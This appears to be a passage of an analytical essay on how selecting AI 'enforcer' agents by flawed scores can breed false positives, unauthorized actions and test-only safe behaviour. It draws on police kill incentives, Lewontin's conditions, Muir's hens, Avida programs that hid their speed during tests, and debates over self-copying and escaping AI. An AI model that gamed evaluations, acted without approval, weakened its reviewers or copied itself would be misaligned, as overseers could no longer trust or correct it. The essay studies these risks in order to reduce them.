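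A unit that found four suspects could therefore earn between 32,000 and 60,000 pesos by killing them all, and nothing by arresting them. Amnesty concluded that the payments had encouraged systematic unlawful killings. The direct cause here is the reward, and the officer's account does not mention promotion by number of killings. The account also cannot show how many killings the payments caused, because there is no comparison with similar units that received none.

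The payments also gave police a reason to kill people they could have arrested. Counting only *correct* catches would not fix this, since police would still have had that reason even if every person killed had been a drug dealer. An AI enforcer can likewise choose between blocking one action, suspending an agent and deleting it. If the score counts only deletions, selection will favour variants that delete agents when a block would have been enough, even if every deleted agent had broken a rule.

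Traffic tickets would suit a study of the three causes better than killings, because each ticket carries an officer's name and should have a matching court record. Researchers could treat reported tickets that never reached a court as probably invented. Comparing the same officers before and after a quota began would show whether they had become quicker to fine drivers. To test for selection, researchers could check whether officers who won promotion had invented, or had courts dismiss, a larger share of their earlier tickets than colleagues who were passed over.

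### How officers differ from AI variants

Officers know how their superiors judge them, and their careers, families and debts give them reasons to care. They can start producing false positives within weeks of a new directive and stop when it ends. A finished AI variant that does not learn from its results cannot respond this way. If it counts harmless behaviour as a violation, it will keep doing so until somebody retrains or replaces it, even after the team stops ranking variants by flags. The quick recovery in Colombia is therefore a poor guide to what would happen after a team selected enforcers by a bad count. Enforcers that see their own scores and rewrite their instructions would be more like the officers.

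Selection is also likely to matter more for AI enforcers than it did for armies. The Colombian study covers 158 brigade commanders over 11 years, who held a command for an average of about a year and a half. A software team could compare 1,000 sets of instructions for an AI enforcer in a day and discard all but one.

Armies also compared brigades unfairly. A brigade in a quiet region had few guerrillas to kill, so its count depended heavily on where it was posted. Promotion by count was therefore partly a matter of luck, which would have weakened selection for both recklessness and skill. Running all the AI variants on the same recorded logs removes much of that luck, so a count that rewards false positives does more harm.

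An AI enforcer most closely resembles the army units in Colombia and Vietnam in reporting its own results. In both countries, distant superiors compared many units by a single figure that the units themselves supplied. Acemoglu and colleagues quote the economist Canice Prendergast's rule against performance pay for anyone who both diagnoses a problem and cures it. An enforcer does both when it decides what counts as a violation, acts on it and logs a success.

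Independent checks can help in both cases, by reducing the reward for bad effort among officers and by changing which variant wins. In the earlier invented example of catches and false positives, the top-scoring of 100 variants was 3.5 points worse than average when every false positive counted as a success. If reviewers struck out three quarters of each variant's false positives before the ranking, the top scorer would be about 4 points better than average. It would match the average if they struck out 44%, so even fairly mediocre reviewers could make the selection useful rather than harmful.

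Enforcers must not be able to weaken the checks on their work. Colombian officers had a motive to weaken the courts, but an AI variant could weaken its review process even without a motive. If it raises so many flags that reviewers start approving them in batches, more of its false positives will count as catches and it will rise in the ranking. A team can prevent this by having reviewers examine the same number of randomly chosen flags from every variant, then scaling the results up to each variant's total number of flags.

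## Whether human choice among enforcers amounts to evolution

A software team can copy its best enforcer, alter the copies and choose again, which armies could not do with a commander they promoted for a high count. If this process is a form of evolution, over many rounds it could build up traits that no variant had at the start and that nobody wanted.

### Lewontin's conditions and four ways to use a winner

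In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin proposed three conditions that together are enough for evolution by natural selection. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich ask what follows if AI development meets these conditions.

1. Variation: individuals in a population differ from one another.
2. Differential reproduction: individuals with some traits leave more offspring than others.
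3. Heredity: offspring resemble their parents in the traits that affect reproduction.

The conditions do not require genes, and they are the same whether a predator or a dog breeder does the selecting. An enforcer's offspring would be any new enforcer that a team builds from it. The table applies the conditions to four practices.

| Practice | Variation | Differential reproduction | Heredity |
|---|---|---|---|
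| Choosing one variant once | Yes | One survives, but none has offspring | None |
| Retraining from the winner | Yes | Only the winner has offspring | Strong, through the weights |
| Seeding new enforcers with the winner's data, prompts or code | Yes | The winner contributes the most | Partial, possibly from several parents |
| Letting enforcers copy themselves | Only if some copies change | The best copiers have the most offspring | Nearly complete |

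Choosing one variant once is selection without evolution. The choice can put a variant that games the evaluation into use, but it cannot make that variant worse. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses a broader definition of evolution. A population evolves if interactions with its environment affect fitness and so change the mix of variants, even if nothing reproduces. Under this definition, discarding 99 of 100 enforcers might count as evolution.

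Retraining from the winner meets all three conditions and lets small changes add up. Suppose a team can make 200 variants, the score contains no error, and each variant differs from its parent by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the team makes all 200 from the original enforcer and chooses once, the winner will be about 2.7 points above the original. If it makes 20 at a time and builds each batch from the previous winner, the tenth winner will be about 19 points above the original. Improvements usually run out before then, as they did in the loops that rewrote instructions. But a fault that raises the score can build up in the same way, and after ten rounds it could be far larger than any fault in a single batch of 200.

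When a team seeds new enforcers with the winner's data, prompts or code, traits can pass between separate lines, even lines with different base models. Boudry and Friederich call this horizontal transmission and argue that it makes the process less like ordinary natural selection, because a variant can inherit traits from more than one line. If the team keeps a few older variants in reserve but updates them all with the winner's code, a fault in that code will reach the reserve too.

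A winning enforcer can also pass on what it picked up in use. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) review the security of agents that modify themselves. They note that a malicious instruction that would normally affect one session can persist by entering an agent's stored memory, tools or weights. In Hermes, an open-source framework for such agents, all 40 attacks they tried persisted. An attacker who planted misleading text in the logs that a winning enforcer learned from might therefore influence its successors as well.

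If an operator let enforcers copy themselves, perhaps to cover a sudden rise in traffic, humans would no longer control their reproduction. If the copies were exact, no new traits would appear, but whichever variant copied itself most readily would become the most common. If the copies also changed, for example by storing different things in memory, the enforcement score would matter only as far as it affected copying. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) warns against giving AI agents the power to replicate, since selection could then favour "virality".

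Enforcers would have an additional advantage over other self-copying programs, because they can shut down their competitors. A variant that tended to mistake rival enforcers for rule-breakers would free up computing power for its own copies. It would spread even if it did not represent this benefit.

### Traits that spread although nobody chose them

When people decide which enforcers have offspring, they choose the score, but other traits can change along with it. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, use a form of the breeder's equation that covers several traits at once:

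Δz = Gβ

Δz lists the change in each trait's average over one generation. β, the selection gradient, lists how strongly each trait affects an individual's relative number of offspring when the other traits are held constant. G is a matrix containing the inherited variance of each trait and the inherited covariance of each pair, which is positive if the two traits tend to be high together.

Consider two traits of an enforcer, its correct catches (C) and its unauthorized actions (U), such as shutting down an agent without the approval that the rules require. The equation becomes

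change in C = G_CC × β_C + G_CU × β_U

change in U = G_CU × β_C + G_UU × β_U

If a team selects only on catches, β_U is zero. Unauthorized actions still change by G_CU × β_C, because variants that catch more also tend to act without approval.

In an invented example, the standard deviation is 3 for catches and 2 for unauthorized actions, and the correlation between them is 0.5. All the differences are inherited and the test has no error, so G_CC is 9, G_UU is 4 and G_CU is 3. If the team builds the next batch from the sixth of its variants with the most catches, β_C is about 0.5. The table shows the average change after one round of keeping the top sixth by this score and by each of two others.

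| Score used for selection | Change in catches | Change in unauthorized actions |
|---|---|---|
| C | +4.5 | +1.5 |
| C − 0.75U | +3.9 | 0 |
| C − U | +3.4 | −0.6 |

Preventing any rise in unauthorized actions would reduce the team's progress on catches by about an eighth. That is a modest loss, but the team can prevent the rise only if it has a way to detect unauthorized actions.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) makes a related distinction for AI systems that design their own successors. People control which systems receive computing power, but the systems determine which successors are likely to appear. With enforcers, the owners set β by choosing the score, while G depends on the base model and on how the team makes its variants. Owners can have full control over β and still know very little about G.

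The covariance between an enforcer's catches and its unauthorized actions could be positive or negative. An enforcer that waits for approval will miss violations that finish before approval arrives, which would make the covariance positive. But a model that follows its instructions closely may also apply the rules better, in which case selection for catches would reduce unauthorized actions.

Before selecting any variants, a team could run a batch of them through sessions in which acting without approval would produce extra catches, then calculate the covariance between the two. In the simulated market run by Pilgrim and colleagues, this test would have given a useful warning, because accuracy and token use were strongly correlated even without selection. The covariance is most reliable for predicting the next round only, since selection and new variation both change it, so the team would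 need to measure it again from time to time.

### Choosing single hens or whole cages

A trait can also spread because it harms competitors. Egg producers often keep several hens in one cage, where hens with untrimmed beaks may peck each other to death. A breeder who picks the hens that lay the most eggs may be picking bullies, which lay more partly because their cage mates lay less.

*Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages* (1996) describes how William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, selected whole cages of hens instead. He housed hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each family as a group. The results changed within two generations.

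| | Second generation | Fourth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen originally housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living about twice as long, and the rest from hens laying at a higher rate. The death rate fell to about that of unselected hens that lived alone (9.1%), where no other hen could peck them.

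For the other method, Muir and James Craig used a commercial line that breeders had selected mainly on individual performance. In cages of 12 hens with untrimmed beaks, about 89% of the commercial hens died, compared with 54% of unselected hens and 20% of the hens from Muir's line. The commercial line had different ancestors, so the method of selection may not explain the whole difference.

Muir's later work on Japanese quail, *Incorporation of Competitive Effects in Forest Tree or Animal Breeding Programs* (2005), gives a fairer comparison. He selected two lines for body weight over 23 cycles. In one line he considered only a bird's inherited effect on its own weight, and weight did not rise while mortality increased. In the other he also considered the bird's inherited effect on its penmates, and weight rose by about 0.5 grams per cycle.

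Enforcers that work side by side could have the same problem. Suppose nine enforcers share a set of logs, and one variant locks each log while reading it. The variant's own score rises by 10 catches, but each of its eight teammates makes 2 fewer, so the team's total falls by 6. If the owners copied this variant into all nine places, the team would make 54 fewer catches than it did without the variant. Testing each variant as a team of nine copies would reveal the loss before deployment.

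A team of copies also resembles one of Muir's cages in how closely its members are related. The hens in each cage came from one family, so the cage's output reflected how hens of that family treated each other. If a team contained nine unrelated variants, its total would be much weaker evidence about any one of them, and selection between teams would work more slowly.

Team scores are still vulnerable to a bad metric. Muir counted eggs, which hens cannot fake, but a team of nine enforcers could raise its flag count ninefold if they all reported the same violation, without preventing any more harm.

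### Organisms that stopped replicating during a test

Breeding animals for a visible trait is fairly easy if the trait looks the same in the test as in ordinary life. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers, includes a case in which the trait looked different in the test.

The biologist Charles Ofria worked with Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. Programs can speed up their replication by performing certain calculations on numbers they receive. Ofria wanted a population in which replication did not get faster. The system moved each new mutant to a separate test environment and measured how fast it replicated. It deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent and returned the others to the population.

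Replication kept getting faster anyway. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and that the programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers. A program that did not replicate during the test could not be faster than its parent, so it passed and then replicated quickly in the main population.

He then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. This helped, but some programs evolved to perform the speed-raising calculations randomly, only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had about a 50% chance of passing. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates in the main population along each line of descent and deleting any program that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

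These programs could not have known that they were in a test. Some mutants happened to do nothing when given the test's inputs, and the test removed their competitors. An enforcer variant could pass a safety test in the same way if every test session contained the same fictional company name and the variant happened to behave cautiously when that name appeared.

Changing the names would remove that cue, but behaviour that varies at random is harder to catch. If a variant takes an unauthorized action in 1% of sessions, a test of 100 sessions will miss it about 37% of the time. Monitoring the variant and its descendants in ordinary use, as Ofria eventually did, gives many more chances to catch it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) likewise recommends that evaluators assess a system's updates and whole lineage as well as its current state.

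The account includes no published figures. Avida's programs reproduce by themselves over a very large number of generations, whereas a team breeding enforcers would run far fewer rounds and decide in each one which variants to copy.

### Can a safety test favour variants that only appear safe?

Lin and colleagues include "deceptive evolution" among seven effects they expect to make faults worse in self-modifying agents. The worry is that a safety evaluation removes variants that look unsafe, and so favours those that look safe whether or not they are.

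In an invented example, a pool of 1,000 enforcers contains 900 that are safe, 90 that are openly unsafe and 10 that behave safely only in tests. The evaluation passes all the safe enforcers and all those that behave safely only in tests, but only 10% of the openly unsafe ones. After one round, 900 safe enforcers remain, along with 9 that are openly unsafe and 10 that only appear safe. The unsafe share has fallen from 10% to about 2%. More than half of the remaining unsafe enforcers are ones the test cannot detect, but this undetectable group is still only about 1% of the pool.

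If the deceptive enforcers were otherwise identical to the safe ones, more rounds of the same test would leave them at about 1%. They would spread only if they had an advantage outside the test. Suppose the team copies enforcers in proportion to their catches in live use, and the deceptive ones make 20% more catches because they act without authorization when nobody is testing them. They would outnumber the safe ones after about 25 rounds. In Avida, fast replication provided the equivalent advantage.

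The digital organisms support both parts of the claim, since the test failed to detect the fast replicators and their speed outside the test made them spread. The support is much weaker for enforcers built on language models. The Hermes attacks show that planted faults can persist, but nobody was choosing among competing variants by a safety score. A direct experiment could use a simulated market like the one Pilgrim and colleagues ran, with payments for catches and a safety test before each round of copying. Researchers would then check whether behaviour in the test diverged from behaviour outside it, and compare the results with a population that had no safety test.

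### Selfish AI or docile AI?

Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety director who also proposed the Leviathan, argued in 2023 that competition would produce selfish AI. According to Boudry and Friederich's summary, he reasons that AI development will meet Lewontin's conditions because there are many systems, some are more successful than others, and developers copy the features of the successful ones. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures. Altruism evolves only in particular circumstances, such as when it helps relatives or when others return the favour, and Hendrycks doubts that these will apply to AI systems much more capable than people. He therefore expects the most ruthless systems to spread.

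Boudry and Friederich reply that the argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions cover any selection, including breeding, but the tendency toward selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody decides who reproduces. When people decide, the result depends on what they want. Breeders have made many dog breeds meek and obedient by not breeding aggressive dogs. AI is similarly "domesticated" as long as people control which systems get successors, and it would "go feral" if systems began copying themselves unsupervised.

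They caution that domesticated does not mean safe, since people have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. The comparison is awkward for enforcers because their owners want them to act forcefully against other AI systems but obey people, much as the owner of a guard dog wants it to attack intruders but not visitors. Whether selection can produce both traits depends on how closely they are linked.

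The economist Tyler Cowen objected that Hendrycks had offered no formal model, and in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* he asked for one with two features. The first is that people will reproduce the AI systems that please them, at least initially. The second is that people can set terms for AI systems as they do for human employees, rewarding good work and withdrawing investment from systems that shirk. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* includes the first feature, because people in that model decide which systems to support.

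Cowen's point is reassuring only if the systems that please people also serve them well. Owners of an enforcer mostly see its reports, and a report of 50 violations may please them more than a correct report of 3. Choosing enforcers by owner satisfaction would then have much the same effect as choosing them by the number of violations they report.

Undesirable traits do not have to be selfish. Pilgrim and colleagues count Ramsey and Tao (2026) among those who warn about AI evolution, but that paper is titled *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*. In the token market, for example, the agents became useless even though none of them pursued an interest of its own. So even if selection does not make enforcers selfish, it may still fail to make them good enforcers.

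### The 2026 exchange about control

Two biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, reopened the argument in April 2026 with *Evolvable AI*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. This is close to Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domesticated and feral AI. Both groups agree that self-copying AI in the wild would be dangerous, but they disagree about how safe breeding is and how near the ecosystem scenarios might be.

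Müller and colleagues argue that the comparison with farm animals is misleading. People bred animals for traits such as milk or fur, which had no effect on who was in control, but they breed AI for cognitive ability, which could help it escape control. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. Müller and colleagues expect ability and uncontrollability to rise together, while Boudry expects them to be unrelated, so in Lande and Arnold's terms they disagree about a covariance.

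Neither side has measured the covariance between capability and obedience. The chess example is weak evidence about enforcers, because a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an enforcer may have permission to read private messages and shut down other systems. An enforcer could raise its score by finding a new way to use those permissions. More capable enforcers may not be less obedient, but the chess example doesn't justify assuming that the covariance is zero.

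A related objection, from *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026), is that people will have to judge increasingly complex AI by its outward performance, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to rule out. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* accepts that this is probably true and carries some risk, but notes that breeders worked this way for thousands of years without understanding genetics.

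Human control of breeding has not always prevented harmful results. The commercial hens in Muir and Craig's comparison came from a fully domesticated line, yet most of them died in shared cages. People had controlled every generation and had chosen a sensible trait, but they had not considered how a hen's output harmed the other hens.

The two sides also disagree about deception. Hendrycks argued that a selfish AI might pretend to be docile so that people would keep it. Boudry and Friederich find this close to circular, because the AI would already need to be selfish. The Avida programs are a partial counterexample, since they evolved to conceal their speed without having any motives. Boudry accepts that blind evolution can produce such deception, but says it would take many generations in which deceptive systems did better than honest ones. He also thinks current AI developers select against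 deception by retraining models that show signs of it. That retraining does select against the deception developers detect, but it puts no pressure on deception that nobody notices.

His other argument is that a deployed language model has nothing at stake, since its future copies do not depend on whether it deceives anyone. He quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on parameters and training methods, not on whole systems that have to survive. This describes ordinary training reasonably well but fits enforcers poorly, because a team that ranks finished enforcers by their results and builds the next batch from the winner is selecting whole systems. Under that selection, an enforcer whose false reports go unnoticed will have more successors.

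Control over reproduction may also be spread among many people. Müller and colleagues point out that anyone can copy and modify openly available models, so users, hobbyists and attackers all influence which ones spread. Boudry replies that people bred most crops and dogs this way, and that many breeders with different tastes are unlikely to push every line in the same direction. That holds for dogs, but vendors of enforcers might all compete on one public benchmark. A flaw in the benchmark would then push all their products the same way, even with no single person in charge.

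### When enforcers become the selection pressure

Boudry thinks that some self-copying AI will probably get loose eventually, by accident or because somebody releases it, and that people will need docile AI to hunt it down, which would make the docile AI an enforcer.

Imperfect enforcement would also change the self-copying programs it targets. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, compares control measures with antibiotics. Bacteria that survive a drug produce the next generation, so widespread use leads to resistance. If enforcers removed 99% of self-copying programs and the other 1% survived because of some inherited difference, the survivors' offspring would be much harder to catch. Boudry agrees, but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which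 has lasted for decades without a catastrophe.

To keep up in such a contest, the teams that make enforcers would have to select new variants more often and would have less time to check each winner for unauthorized actions or false positives. They might also be tempted to let enforcers copy themselves, because waiting for human approval would slow the response. That would remove the control over reproduction that Boudry's case for optimism depends on.

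It is uncertain how close AI systems are to evolving in this way. Müller and colleagues cite two studies in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They say the copying did not result from evolution but could allow it to begin. A reader of *What Does AI Want?* raised the case of OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The case shows people can lose control of agents for a while, but it is not evidence of evolution, which would require the agents to leave altered copies that competed with one another.

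Müller and colleagues want reproduction to stay under complete, centralised human control. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, though he distrusts the general precautionary principle they appeal to. He argues that excessive caution about nuclear power has caused early deaths from air pollution, and that a ban on a genetically modified rice has led to stunted growth and blindness. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot act on the difference between breeding and an ecosystem until someone defines it in measurable terms, and they propose an "evolvability risk assessment". For enforcers, such an assessment could start with facts a team can easily record: how many rounds of selection produced the current version, which weights, prompts and data it inherited, and whether a person approved each copy.
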